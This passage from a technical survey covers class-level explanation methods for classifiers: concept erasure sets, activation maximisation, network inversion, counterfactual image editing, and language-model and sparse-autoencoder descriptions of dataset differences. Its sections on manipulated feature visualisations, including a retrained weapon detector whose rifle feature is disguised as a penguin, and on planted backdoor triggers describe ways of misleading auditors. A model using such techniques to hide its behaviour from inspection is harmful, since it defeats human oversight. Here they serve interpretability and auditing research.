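An abductive set should keep the label whichever of the other concepts are present. With 300 concepts, checking every combination is impossible. Canizales and colleagues check only the case where all the others are erased, and assume that restoring a concept never moves the prediction away from the original label. This assumption could easily fail. For example, activations with only "beak" left might still give the original label, "hummingbird", but restoring "blue" might change it to "jay".

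They tested the assumption by taking the 50 abductive sets with the highest coverage in a group and restoring up to ten random concepts, one at a time, in five images per set. In the eight groups with enough images, the label stayed the same in 52.5% to 99.1% of the checks. The lowest figure was for rivers that a network labelled as annual crops, and the figure for cars was 72%. Many of the abductive sets are therefore sufficient only when most other concepts are absent, which is a much weaker guarantee than the formal definition gives.

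However, Canizales and colleagues prove that a minimal contrastive set doesn't depend on the assumption. If erasing only part of the set changed the label, that part would be a smaller contrastive set, so the original wouldn't be minimal.

But the proof requires checking every smaller subset, and two of their three search methods shrink a set by removing one concept at a time. Suppose that erasing A alone changes the label, erasing any two of A, B and C restores it, and erasing all three changes it again. Starting from all three, the search couldn't remove any one concept without restoring the label, so it would miss the smaller set {A}. Trying every set of one or two concepts, starting with the smallest, avoids this error.

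### Results that depend on the erasure method and vocabulary

The erasure method affects both the concepts and their coverage. The table shows the set with the highest coverage for cars that a ResNet18 classified correctly. With LEACE, the search found no abductive sets for this group before it reached its limits.

| Erasure method | Type of set | Concepts | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal | Abductive | flight (negative) | 88% |
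| SpLiCE | Abductive | wagon, continental, golf, civic | 17% |
| Orthogonal | Contrastive | drive; flight, animal, wild, hunter, farm (all negative) | 19% |
| SpLiCE | Contrastive | civic | 47% |
| LEACE | Contrastive | wheel; barrier (negative) | 89% |

Civic, golf and continental are presumably car models or makes. The first row is harder to interpret, because the absence of flight doesn't distinguish a car from a cat. Orthogonal erasure keeps any part of the activations that the vocabulary doesn't describe. That part may already bring the network close to the label "car", so that a single concept is enough to fix the label.

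For satellite images of annual crops, the concepts with the highest coverage included "fairy" and "coal" for CLIP, "plate" and "tennis" for a ResNet18, and "memorial", "jacket" and "ghost" for a VGG19. Canizales and colleagues treat irrelevant concepts as possible signs of spurious reasoning. A simpler explanation is that the method gives the directions the wrong names. It can only use words from its vocabulary, which comes from captions of everyday photographs, and these seldom describe fields from above. The direction it names "fairy" may therefore matter to the network but represent something unrelated to fairies.

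High coverage doesn't help choose the right word. Erasing any one of "brown", "box" or "tennis" changed the ResNet18's label for almost every crop image.

Translating activations into CLIP's space causes further errors, especially for VGG19. In a check on selected images, translating them there and back, without any erasure, reduced the measured strength of "horns" from 0.99 to 0.44 for VGG19 and from 0.77 to 0.65 for ResNet18. Canizales and colleagues suggest that this may explain why VGG19 had the most implausible sets.

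Canizales and colleagues also removed concepts from the images themselves. For example, an image-editing model replaced the sea and freight around ships, or the drivers and parking areas around cars. The concepts came from contrastive sets, so erasing them from the activations had changed the label. Yet 96% of the edited images kept their original label, and the removed concepts were still positive in the activations. They think that the network infers the concepts from context, such as the sea from the ship. Alternatively, the vector for "sea" may partly represent ships. In either case, a concept set that correctly predicts the effect of editing the activations may not predict the effect of editing the image.

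## Generating and editing inputs to match a label

When we erase a concept from the activations, we may create a state that no real image would produce. We can avoid this by giving the classifier complete inputs, either new ones generated to get a certain label or real ones with one property changed.

### Activation maximisation

Activation maximisation searches for an input that gives a class the highest possible score. Inverse classification also looks for an input with a chosen label, but it stays close to a given input. Activation maximisation can start from random noise or plain grey. *Application of Sensitivity Analysis Methods for Studying Neural Network Models* (2025) adds a penalty R(x) to the search, which is large for images that look unnatural. If s(x) is the score of the class, the objective is

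x* = the image x that maximises s(x) − λR(x)

where λ sets the weight of the penalty. The search repeats one small step many times:

x ← x + ε∇[s(x) − λR(x)]

The gradient ∇ shows how to change each pixel to raise the objective, and ε is the size of the step. The network's weights stay fixed. A common penalty is total variation, the sum of the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels. A row of pixels with the values 0, 1, 0, 1 has a total variation of 3, while 0, 0, 1, 1 has a total variation of 1, so the penalty discourages speckle more than it discourages clean edges.

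Most researchers maximise a class's score rather than its probability. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) explains that a class can have a high probability because the other scores are low. With two classes, scores of 5 and 0 give the first class a probability of 0.993, and so do scores of 1 and −4. A search that maximised the probability of "hummingbird" could therefore succeed by lowering the score for "jay", without adding anything typical of hummingbirds. But the label depends on which score is highest, so maximising one class's score alone can miss features that matter because they lower other classes' scores.

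The same search works for any neuron or direction in a network, and researchers call the resulting pictures feature visualisations.

### Why an unconstrained search produces noise

Without a penalty, the search usually returns an image that looks like static. *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots* (Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues, 2024) describes the typical result as high-frequency patterns, in which colours change abruptly from one pixel to the next.

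The number of pixels largely explains this. Many ImageNet classifiers receive 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 numbers between 0 and 1. Suppose that changing any one of them by 0.01 in the right direction raises the class score by 0.0001. If the effects add up, changing all of them raises the score by about 15, although nobody would notice the difference in the image. The search can therefore reach a very high score long before the image shows a beak. Adversarial examples rely on the same weakness.

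*Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) identifies passing gradients back through many convolutional blocks as a major source of this noise. In the early layers of an image generator, even a simple search produced clear pictures. A class score comes at the end of a network, so its gradient has to pass through every block.

### Making the pictures readable

One remedy is to shift, rotate or rescale the image at random before each step, so that a pattern that works only at exact pixel positions stops raising the score. Another is to build the image from waves of different frequencies instead of separate pixels. MACO, a method from 2023, keeps the strength of each frequency at a value typical of photographs and changes only how the waves line up.

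An adversarially robust network also gives clearer pictures. Its training makes it much less sensitive to tiny coordinated changes, so the search has to make visible changes to raise the score. This is why Neuhaus and colleagues used a robust network to picture the components of their class-wise PCA. But most classifiers in use are not robust, and pictures from a robust network may not apply to them. *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* (Luu, Le and colleagues, 2025) therefore explains ordinary classifiers using an image generator instead of a robust model.

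A generator restricts the search to images it can produce, most of which look realistic. *DEXTER* (2025) adjusts the words of a text prompt for Stable Diffusion, a model that turns text into pictures, so that the classifier gives the resulting pictures a higher probability for the class. Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) object in *VITAL* that using a generator makes it unclear which parts of a picture come from the classifier and which from the generator.

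VITAL records how the activations in each channel of a few layers are distributed over real images of the class, then changes the generated picture until its activations have a similar distribution. A picture covered in beaks would activate a beak channel in far more places than a real image would, so the method discourages the repetitive patterns common in older visualisations. The table shows results for a ResNet50. The first column of numbers gives the share of generated pictures that the network itself assigned to the intended class, and the second gives the share that CLIP, which was not used to make them, assigned to that class.

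| Pictures | Recognised by the ResNet50 | Recognised by CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Search over frequencies | 21.3% | 6.7% |
| MACO | 29.4% | 12.9% |
| DeepInversion | 100% | 29.9% |
| VITAL | 99.9% | 66.6% |
| Real photographs | – | 69.1% |

The first two methods maximise the class score, yet the network usually gives their pictures another label, presumably because the search raises other scores even more. In a study with 58 participants who described pictures in their own words, the descriptions were also much closer to the class name for VITAL's pictures than for those of the other methods.

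However, a recognisable picture may not show what the classifier uses. Matching the activations of real hummingbird photographs could reproduce the sky in them, even if sky does not affect the class score. Görgün and colleagues reduce this problem for neurons inside the network, where grass may accompany a bird's beak, by weighting each activation by its relevance. For classes, their standard method simply matches the activations of randomly selected images from the class.

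### Misleading visualisations

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, tested whether a feature visualisation reliably shows what a unit responds to in real images. They first built networks in which it does not. In one, a new output unit takes input from a feather unit, a doughnut unit and a small classifier that distinguishes photographs from the images generated during the search for a visualisation. The new unit copies the feather unit when the input is a photograph and the doughnut unit otherwise, so the search produces an image of a doughnut. When they replaced every unit in the last layer of Inception-V1, an older image network, in this way, its accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

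They also manipulated the visualisations of a ResNet-50 without using a separate classifier. They added computations that output zero for every natural image but respond to the much stronger activations that a search reaches. All 512 units in one layer then had nearly identical visualisations, but the network's accuracy did not change.

These networks are artificial, so Geirhos and colleagues also examined an ordinary Inception-V1. They compared the activations for a class's visualisation with those for photographs of the class. On their scale, 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class, and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. The similarity was close to 0 through about the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. In the earlier layers, the activations for a visualisation of "cat" were therefore no more similar to those for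 a photograph of a cat than to those for a photograph of a pizza.

Their third argument is mathematical. They prove that, for neural networks in general, knowing a function's highest and lowest values and the inputs that produce them is not enough to predict whether its value for another input is closer to the highest or the lowest. For example, two classifiers might both give their highest score, 1, to the same generated picture and their lowest, 0, to a black image, while the first gives every hummingbird photograph 0.9 and the second gives each of them 0.1.

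An auditor could discover the extra parts in these manipulated networks by inspecting the architecture. Bareeva and colleagues showed that retraining can have a similar effect without adding any. Their method keeps the activations for real images almost the same, but reshapes the score along the route from the starting noise to a chosen picture. Along this route, the gradient at an image x is

γ(target − x)

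Each step of the search then multiplies the distance to the target by 1 − εγ. If εγ is 0.1, 12% of the distance remains after 20 steps. In a ResNet-50, the picture for "wolf spider" took on the eyes and fur pattern of a Dalmatian, and accuracy fell from 76.1% to 75.1%. The same method also hid a fault in a weapon detector that labelled assault rifles as harmless, by making the picture for its rifle feature show a penguin.

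Bareeva and colleagues propose checking which real images activate the feature most. The top 100 images before and after the manipulation overlapped by 84% for the rifle feature and 56% for the spider feature, measured as the percentage of images on either list that appeared on both. Neither the retrained network's list for the rifle feature nor its label for rifles pointed to penguins. But *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits* (2024) describes an attack that changes both the generated pictures and the most activating real images, so this check can fail too.

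Attacks matter mainly to outside auditors, because someone studying their own model has little reason to expect one. The test on the ordinary network is more worrying for everyday use, although it covers only one network and one way of making pictures. VITAL might do better on this test, but partly because it is designed to match the activations of real images directly. The theorem rules out a guarantee that holds for every possible network, but it does not show that pictures of trained networks usually mislead. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualisations to suggest hypotheses, but not to confirm them.

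### Sampling many inputs for one label

Even an accurate picture shows only one way to reach a label. For the model that needs only a bird or a feeder, the search might produce either one, depending on where it starts. Repeating the search from other starting points may produce the other object, or the same picture again.

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, propose sampling images from a distribution instead of looking for a single best image:

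q(x) = p(x) e^(βs(x)) / Z

Here p(x) is the probability of x among natural images, s(x) is the score to explain, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. When β is 0, the samples are natural images. A larger β favours images with higher scores. The resulting distribution differs less from p(x), as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, than any other distribution with the same average score.

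The table applies the formula to an invented "hummingbird" score that is highest for feeders.

| Kind of image | Share of natural images | Score | Share of samples, β = 1 | Share of samples, β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hummingbird | 1% | 6 | 50% | 15% |
| Feeder without a bird | 0.1% | 8 | 37% | 85% |
| Anything else | 98.9% | 0 | 12% | 0% |

Activation maximisation would show only a feeder. Sampling with β = 1 shows both feeders and hummingbirds, but hummingbirds are already rare at β = 2. In principle, s(x) could be either a class score or a sparse autoencoder feature, and Zhou and colleagues applied the method to sparse autoencoder features.

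Hamblin, Saha and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images*, start from 100,000 real images instead. They select the 10,000 with the strongest attributions for one feature of a network and arrange them on a map, with similar attributions close together. They then average the attributions in each part of the map and generate an image from each average. A map like this for a class score could show several ways an image can get that label.

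### Network inversion

Network inversion reconstructs inputs from a chosen output, and many of its methods aim to produce varied inputs. According to *Activation Matching for Explanation Generation* (Suhail, Anand and Sethi, 2025), early methods followed gradients and often produced noise, and later ones added smoothness penalties or pretrained image generators.

*Network Inversion of Convolutional Neural Nets* (2024) trains a new generator for the classifier under study. The generator receives random numbers and a label, and learns to produce images that the classifier gives that label. It could do this by producing the same image every time. *Network Inversion and Its Applications* (2024) reports that a plain label works poorly as an input for producing varied images, so the method hides the label in vectors and matrices. *Network Inversion for Generating Confidently Classified Counterfeits*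 (2025) uses the same approach to generate artificial inputs that a classifier labels with high confidence.

Pattichis, Janampa and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting Neural Networks*, need no generator. They offer two methods, one of which works backwards through the layers:

1. Choose the output probabilities y, such as 0.9 for one class and 0.05 for each of two others.
2. Undo the softmax by taking the logarithm of each probability and subtracting the average logarithm. This gives scores of 1.93, −0.96 and −0.96. Adding the same constant to all three would leave the probabilities unchanged.
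3. Undo the layer's activation function, which has to be one that gives a different output for every input.
4. Find an input to the layer that would produce these values, using the pseudoinverse of its weights.
5. Add a random vector that the layer's weights turn into zero, and repeat steps 3 to 5 for the layer below.
6. Run the finished image through the network to check the result.

Step 5 produces the variety. Suppose a layer adds two inputs and the sum has to be 6. The pseudoinverse gives (3, 3). Adding any multiple of (1, −1) leaves the sum at 6, so (5, 1) and (0, 6) work equally well. In a single-layer network that turns the 784 pixels of a handwritten digit into ten scores, there are at least 774 independent directions in which the pixels can change without changing the scores.

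Their other method works on any architecture. It starts from a random image and repeatedly adjusts it with a root-finding algorithm until the output matches the chosen probabilities. Pattichis and colleagues used it on two vision transformers trained to recognise digits, and the backward method on networks with one, two and six layers. Every image they show gets a probability of at least 0.9 for the intended digit. The images for the one-layer network look slightly like digits, but those for the other networks look like random noise, even though one of the transformers was 99.8% accurate on real digits.

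Pattichis and colleagues present the noise as a vulnerability. For someone looking for shared features, it also illustrates why the class set should contain realistic inputs. The pairs (3, 3), (5, 1) and (0, 6) share a sum of 6, but a person couldn't recognise a weighted sum across hundreds of pixels. The result shows that strokes aren't necessary for the label, but it doesn't prove that the networks ignore the strokes of real digits.

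### InverseScope

Another option is to start from the hidden activations of one input and generate others with similar activations. Luo, Zhou and Dong (2025), in *InverseScope*, do this for language models. Their example is the sentence "John is a doctor." If "Mary is a doctor." produces similar activations and "John hates apples." does not, the activations probably record the profession rather than the name. The method samples texts x with probability

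P(x) ∝ k(d(z(x), ẑ)/ε)

where ẑ contains the activations of the original text, z(x) those of x, and d is the distance between them. The function k falls as the distance grows, and ε sets how close the activations have to be.

Random texts almost never come close enough, so Luo and colleagues train a language model to write texts from activations. They add noise to the activations during training so that the model doesn't just reproduce the original text. In a test on GPT-2 small, an average of 3.5% of the generated texts fell outside the required distance, compared with 10.2% for an earlier method.

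To test whether the activations contain a feature f, such as the profession, they compute the feature consistency rate. This is the share of generated texts with the same value of f as the original, averaged over many originals. They first checked this measure on sentences in which one of two named people gives the other a drink. The rate for the recipient's name was highest in five attention heads, which are components that move information between words. Earlier work had shown that these heads handle names.

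To apply this to a class, we could use every member of the class set as an original and compute the rate for each candidate feature. A high rate wouldn't necessarily mean that the class shares the feature, because the rate is also high when the feature is consistently absent. Agreement can also be high by chance. If 80% of hummingbird photographs show sky, and the generated images show it equally often but at random, they agree with their originals in 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of cases. The activations may also contain a feature that doesn't affect the class score, as with the microscope frames around skin lesions.

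InverseScope would better address the question about a label if it required inputs to have a similar class score instead of similar activations. It also works reliably only for texts of a few dozen words or word parts, and people still have to propose the features.

### Changing one property in many images

Editing real images gives more direct evidence. *Explaining in Style* (2021) introduced StylEx, which finds properties that affect a classifier's output without needing a predefined list of them. It trains an encoder, which converts each photograph into a list of numbers, together with a generator, which converts those numbers back into an image. Changing one of these numbers, called a style coordinate, often changes a single visible property, such as the size of a cat's pupils.

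An ordinary generator might leave out details that matter to the classifier. StylEx therefore gives the generator the classifier's output for each photograph, and penalises it when the classifier responds differently to the rebuilt picture. The search for properties that lead to a class c then works as follows:

1. Collect images to which the classifier assigns other labels.
2. Raise and lower every style coordinate in every image, and record how the score of c changes.
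3. Select the coordinate and direction with the largest average increase.
4. Remove the images in which this change raised the score by more than a set amount.
5. Repeat with the remaining images.

Suppose we start with 100 photographs of jays. Lengthening the beak raises the "hummingbird" score by 3 in 70 of them and has no effect in the rest, so the average increase is 2.1. Adding a feeder raises the score by 4 in only the other 30, so the average increase is 1.2. The search selects the beak first and removes the 70 photographs. Among the remaining 30, the feeder has an average increase of 4, so the search selects it next. The result is a list of alternative edits, with the number of photographs each one accounts for.

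The search can miss a feature because it discards a coordinate if both raising and lowering it increase the average score. For the Iris class that combines two species, making a *versicolor* petal either smaller or larger should favour the class, so the search would discard petal size.

The table shows how often changing up to ten coordinates changed the label, in 1,000 images per classifier.

| Classifier | Ordinary generator | StylEx |
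|---|---|---|
| Perceived age | 93.0% | 93.9% |
| Perceived gender | 82.7% | 83.2% |
| Healthy or sick leaves | 58.2% | 91.2% |
| Species of wild cat | 18.9% | 66.7% |
| Cats or dogs | 15.7% | 25.0% |
| Retinal disease | 0% | 100% |

Because cats and dogs differ in many ways, changing the label in 94% of images took 40 coordinates. Participants recognised most of the properties, and all of them used the word "glasses" to describe the property that most affected perceived age. *Explaining in Style* stresses that such a result describes the classifier, since wearing glasses does not make anyone older.

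### Evidence that observation cannot provide

In the invented collection, every photograph with a feeder had the label "hummingbird", so counting labels could not show whether the classifier used feeders. Editing creates the missing combinations, such as a car next to a feeder. If adding a feeder changes the label of 300 of the 900 other photographs to "hummingbird", the classifier must respond to the feeder or to something else the edit changed.

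StylEx edits images from outside the class, so it can also find a feature like the feeder in the either-one model. Removing feeders from hummingbird photographs would not reveal that feature.

The size of the edit is important too. *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders* (2026) describes two ways to edit an image's representation z. The first reverses one component, changing its value from c to −c, and measures the effect. The second moves z along a component's direction v until a linear copy of the classifier, with weights w, gives exactly the opposite score:

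z′ = z − [2(w · z)/(w · v)] v

If w · z is 2 and w · v is 4, the edit moves z by one unit. If w · v is only 0.5, it moves z by eight. The shorter distance shows that the first component has a much stronger effect on the score. Counting reversals would not reveal this difference, because both edits reverse the score.

### Edits with diffusion models

Recent methods mostly edit images with diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images and can turn pure noise into a picture. These models help by filtering out changes that people can't see. *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) first followed the classifier's gradient within an autoencoder's compressed representation, which produced only imperceptible, adversarial changes. Adding a diffusion model made the changes more meaningful. *Diffusion Counterfactuals for Image Regressors* (2025) describes a similar method that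 computes an adversarial change, adds noise to the image, and uses a diffusion model to remove the noise along with the high-frequency parts of the change.

These methods explain one image at a time. *Explaining in Diffusion* (2024) covers a whole class by using a vision-language model to list properties, applying each to many images, and ranking them by the average change in the classifier's score. It can find only properties on that list. *DiffEx* (2025) instead learns separate directions of change from images and classifier scores. This suits its microscope images of cells, because people may have no words for the differences between them.

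In *Global Counterfactual Directions*, Sobieski and Biecek (2024) found single directions that can reverse a classifier's decision across a whole dataset. Their method finds such a direction from only one image, without access to the classifier's internals. The direction is a very compact explanation of a class, but it may change several visible properties together, and separating them would require further edits.

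### Searching for a planted trigger

Some edits make a network give any image the same label. Someone who tampers with training data can create such a trigger, for example by adding a small yellow square to various photographs and labelling them all "hummingbird". The trained network classifies images normally unless they contain the square. Ordinary hummingbird photographs don't contain it, so studying them would not reveal the trigger.

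A search for triggers looks for one small pattern that works on nearly every input. It replaces part of each image x with the pattern r:

x′ = (1 − m)x + mr

The mask m is 1 where the pattern r covers the image and 0 elsewhere. The search adjusts m and r to make the label as probable as possible across many images while keeping the mask small. An analyst repeats this for every label. The pattern normally has to be fairly large to override the rest of the image, so a label that needs a much smaller one is suspicious.

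A small pattern doesn't prove that anyone tampered with the data. If a feeder alone is enough for the model to predict "hummingbird", the search might draw a feeder. Bareeva and colleagues mention detecting planted triggers as one use of activation maximisation, but their own attack suggests that someone who can plant a trigger might also be able to mislead some searches for it.

### Features from the generator and features the classifier uses

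A generated hummingbird may appear among red flowers because the classifier responds to flowers, or because the generator has learned that the two go together. Comparing generated images with ordinary ones doesn't show which explanation is right. In the sampling example with β = 1, suppose that flowers appear in half of all hummingbird photographs and 5% of other images. Flowers would then appear in about 28% of the samples, compared with 5% of natural images, even if they had no effect on the score. To find out whether they affect it, we have to remove the flowers and measure the score again.

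A generator can also leave out features that the classifier uses. Without information from the classifier, the generator for retinal images produced only healthy-looking eyes, which explains the 0% in the table. A search through its coordinates would have found no visible reason for the diagnosis. Zhou and colleagues similarly criticize methods that search for a text prompt, because a property that is hard to express in words may never appear in the image.

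Keeping edited images realistic can make it harder to change one feature at a time. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (Oueslati, Kirilenko et al., 2026) presents a method that lets users switch named concepts on and off while preserving the correlations between features. This should make the images more plausible, but if switching on "feeder" also makes a bird more likely to appear, a change of label can't be attributed to the feeder alone. The method's classifier is also part of the image generator, so explaining a separate classifier would require running the edited images through that classifier.

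A simple control is to rebuild the images without editing them. If this alone changes 8% of the labels, an edit that changes 10% is weak evidence that the classifier uses the property.

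## Describing a class in words

Editing an image can show whether a classifier uses a feature, but someone has to think of the feature first. Language models can suggest features by comparing inputs that carry a label with inputs that don't and describing how they differ. The result is a phrase, such as "shows a bird feeder", so readers don't have to interpret it as they would a heatmap or a generated picture. The phrase can be wrong, so it needs checking against many more inputs than the model read.

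### Proposing differences and scoring them

Most of these methods have two steps:

1. A language model reads a small sample of the class set and a small sample of the contrast set, and proposes descriptions that fit the first better than the second. The method repeats this with new samples until it has enough proposals.
2. A second model checks each proposal against a much larger number of inputs, usually one at a time.

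If v(x, y) measures how well the description y fits the input x, the score of a proposal is

score(y) = average of v(x, y) over the class set − average of v(x, y) over the contrast set

When v is 1 or 0, the first average is the feature's coverage and the second is the fraction of the contrast set that has the feature. This score is the difference between the two, whereas distinctiveness is their ratio.

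Suppose a language model reads 20 of the invented hummingbird photographs and 20 others, and proposes "shows a bird feeder". Feeders appear in 30 of the 100 hummingbird photographs and 3 of the 900 others, so a perfect checker would give a score of 0.300 − 0.003 = 0.297. A more realistic checker might recognise 90% of the feeders and also report one in 4% of the photographs without a feeder. It would then count about 30 feeders among the hummingbirds (27 real and 3 false) and 39 among the others (3 real and 36 false). The score, which subtracts one rate from the other, falls only slightly, to 0.255, but the distinctiveness, which divides them, falls from 90 to 7, so subtraction is safer when the checker makes mistakes.

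By the same score, a long beak gets 0.85 and sky gets 0.13. But "shows a hummingbird" would get a perfect 1 without explaining anything, so a high score doesn't guarantee a useful description.

### Describing differences between texts

In *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language*, Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022) used GPT-3 to propose descriptions of how two groups of texts differ. GPT-3 could read only five texts from each group at a time, so they mostly chose texts that a classifier could easily assign to the right group. Another model then judged which text fitted the description better in each of 400 random pairs, with one text from each group.

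They tested this on 54 classification tasks where people had already described one of the classes. A smaller version of GPT-3, without special training or the second step, gave a description close to the human one for 7% of the tasks. Training both models for their roles and adding the second step raised this to 61%, and the largest GPT-3 reached 76%. A task counted as solved if any of the top five descriptions was close.

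Some of the descriptions were better than the official ones. Several papers had used one dataset to test whether models can distinguish subjective from objective sentences. The system described the "objective" sentences as plot summaries of films and the "subjective" ones as quotes from film reviews. The sentences did come from those sources, according to the paper that introduced the dataset.

Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions*, dealt with descriptions that are true but useless. If someone compares the writing style of essays with high and low marks, "achieves higher scores" is true of the essays with high marks but doesn't describe their style. Their system therefore gives the language model the user's goal. For the hummingbirds, the goal might be to describe everything in the photographs except the bird.

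One test of the system used 300 pairs of artificial text collections. Each pair differed in two ways, such as topic and language, but only one was relevant to the goal. GPT-4 found the relevant difference in 27% of the pairs when it was given the goal and a second model scored its proposals. This fell to 15% without the goal, 8% without the scoring, and 5% without either. Newer language models would probably do better, but the large effect of scoring suggests that a plausible first answer is often wrong.

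The automatic scores can also be too high. Complaints about legroom were more common in reviews of a low-cost airline than in reviews of its parent company. The automatic score for this difference was 0.38, but human readers put it at 0.16. The automatic scores were higher than the human ones in all five examples that Zhong and colleagues discuss in detail, although the two sets of scores ranked their 13 confirmed findings in a fairly similar order. The human readers checked only texts the system had not used, which guards against descriptions that fit the original samples by accident.

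### VisDiff

*Describing Differences in Image Sets with Natural Language* (Dunlap, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) extended the approach to images with a method called VisDiff. One model captions 20 images from each group, and GPT-4 proposes differences from the captions alone. CLIP then measures how similar each image in the full sets is to each proposal. Because CLIP gives a degree of similarity rather than a yes or no, VisDiff ranks proposals by AUC, which measures how well the similarities separate the two sets.

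Dunlap and colleagues built a test of 187 pairs of image sets with known differences. The table shows the results for the 50 hardest pairs, such as people practising yoga in the mountains and people meditating there. A partly correct description counts as half correct, and CLIP ranked the proposals in every case.

| What the proposing model received | Top description correct | Best of the top five correct |
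|---|---|---|
| Captions, read by GPT-4 | 61% | 80% |
| All 40 images in one grid, seen by GPT-4V | 57% | 74% |
| All 40 images in one grid, seen by LLaVA-1.5 | 28% | 43% |
| The difference between the two sets' average representations | 12% | 23% |

The last approach works when one group has something that the other lacks. Subtracting ordinary images from clip art leaves something like "clip art", but subtracting dogs from cats leaves nothing that makes sense in words.

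A class set built from assigned labels usually contains some mislabeled inputs, so it matters how well the method works on impure sets. When Dunlap and colleagues swapped 30% of the images between the two sets, the accuracy of the top description fell from 63% to 49%, a fairly small loss for so much noise.

The captions are a more serious weakness for finding spurious features. The caption for a photo of a hummingbird at a feeder may mention only the bird, and captions are unlikely to mention compression artefacts. If a feature never appears in the captions, GPT-4 is unlikely to propose it, and CLIP can only rank the features that GPT-4 proposes.

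### Showing a model many images at once

Many newer models accept several images directly, which might make captions unnecessary. In *More Images, More Problems?*, Das, Bulat and colleagues (2026) tested how well such models compare images, including whether they could identify the kind of object that appears in all of three to eight photographs. LLaVA-OneVision, with 7 billion parameters, was right 71.5% of the time. Two models of similar size, Qwen2-VL and InternVL2, scored 58.6% and 45.2%.

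These are low scores for an easy task. The researchers had excluded very small objects, and each question had only one right answer. Results from a counting task suggest that the models struggle to combine information from different images. When all the objects to be counted were in one photograph, adding as many as 34 irrelevant photographs lowered LLaVA-OneVision's accuracy from 79.0% to 66.5%. When the objects were spread over two photographs, adding irrelevant ones lowered it from 75.0% to 12.5%.

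The length of the input seems to matter more than the number of images. Das and colleagues made each image's representation four to eight times shorter, and the models counted better despite receiving less detail. Training on similar tasks raised LLaVA-OneVision's score for finding the common object to 75.5%.

All the models in these tests are small and date from about 2024, so the results don't show what the best current models can do. But a class set can contain hundreds of images, and an important feature may appear in only 30% of them. Asking about one image at a time and counting the answers avoids comparing all the images at once, and also gives the feature's coverage.

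### Finding predictive features before naming them

The proposing model sees only a few examples at a time, so it can easily miss a rare feature. Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, avoid this by selecting features statistically and using a language model only to name them. Their method, HypotheSAEs, works on texts:

1. Convert each text to a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning, and train a sparse autoencoder on these lists.
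2. Predict the label from the autoencoder's features with a regression that penalises the total size of the weights. The penalty sets most weights to zero, and the features that remain are the selected ones.
3. For each selected feature, show a language model some texts that activate it and some that don't, and ask what distinguishes them.

The regression is fit on all the features together, so it tends to drop a feature that adds little to the others. Every text contributes to the selection, but the language model has to describe only the few features selected. This made HypotheSAEs more than ten times faster and cheaper than recent methods that rely on language models throughout.

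Movva and colleagues evaluate a description with a separation score. For a class label, this is the absolute difference between the share of texts with the described property that belong to the class and the share of texts without the property that do. The table shows both kinds of score for the invented photographs.

| Feature | Coverage minus share of the contrast set | Separation score |
|---|---|---|
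| Long beak | 0.90 − 0.05 = 0.85 | 0.67 − 0.01 = 0.66 |
| Feeder | 0.30 − 0.003 = 0.30 | 0.91 − 0.07 = 0.84 |
| Sky | 0.80 − 0.67 = 0.13 | 0.12 − 0.06 = 0.06 |

The first score is highest for features that most members of the class share, and the second for features that best predict the class. Someone looking for spurious features would probably want to see both, because a feeder is easy to overlook when beaks and plumage rank highest.

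A feature may predict the label well and still get a bad name. Movva and colleagues prove a limit on how much this can matter:

|S(description) − S(feature)| ≤ (1 − r) / q

S is the separation score. r is the smaller of two shares: the share of texts fitting the description that activate the feature, and the share of texts activating the feature that fit the description. q is the smaller of the share of all texts that don't fit the description and the share of all texts that don't activate the feature. If the feature has a separation score of 0.50, r is 0.85 and q is 0.95, the right-hand side is 0.16, so the description must have a separation score of at least 0.34. If r were only 0.50, the right-hand side would be 0.53, and the description might not predict the label at all.

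Movva and colleagues applied the method to news headlines, speeches in the US Congress and restaurant reviews. The method produced 60 descriptions, of which 45 were statistically significant predictors, compared with at most 24 for any of three other methods. For example, headlines that mentioned surprise or shock tended to attract more readers, while those with a question for the reader tended to attract fewer.

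In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) use an existing autoencoder for a large language model instead of training one. Its more than 61,000 features already have descriptions. For each feature, they calculate the share of texts in each dataset that activate it, then subtract one share from the other. This scores every feature at once. When they compared the outputs of various chatbots, the method found differences that were larger on average than those proposed by a language model, at between a half and an eighth of the cost.

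The same counts can show which features occur together. Jiang and colleagues added ten artificial texts to 990 ordinary ones. Some of the ten combined Croatian with many emojis, and others combined baseball rules with slang. The autoencoder's features revealed these combinations, but a language model given all the texts found them only in some runs, depending on the order of the texts. Such combinations matter for classes with rare subgroups, where a feature may be informative only together with another.

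Peng, Movva and colleagues have since argued in *Position* that sparse autoencoders are best at finding unknown concepts. They accept that autoencoders may be less effective for acting on known concepts, and think this explains many of the negative results about them.

Two studies from 2026 build on the method. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* changes the regression to account for properties the researcher already knows about. For example, if most hummingbird photographs were taken in gardens, lawns and fences would predict the label. Including "garden" in the regression would leave only features that help predict the label beyond what "garden" already predicts.

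*Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) looks for features of the class "AI-generated text" and builds classifiers from them. Because these classifiers compute their labels from the features, accurate descriptions of the features directly explain the classifiers. A common way to check a feature's description is to give a language model only the description and ask it to predict where in a new text the feature is active. The correlation between the predicted and actual activations measures how good the description is.

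### Describing a unit with labelled concepts

INVERT, from *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition*, takes a unit of a network, which can be the output for a class, and searches for the combination of labelled concepts that best matches the unit's activations. It doesn't need a language model. The match is again measured by the AUC. If a unit has activations of 9, 7 and 4 for three images with a concept and 5 and 2 for two images without it, the image with the concept has the higher activation in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83.

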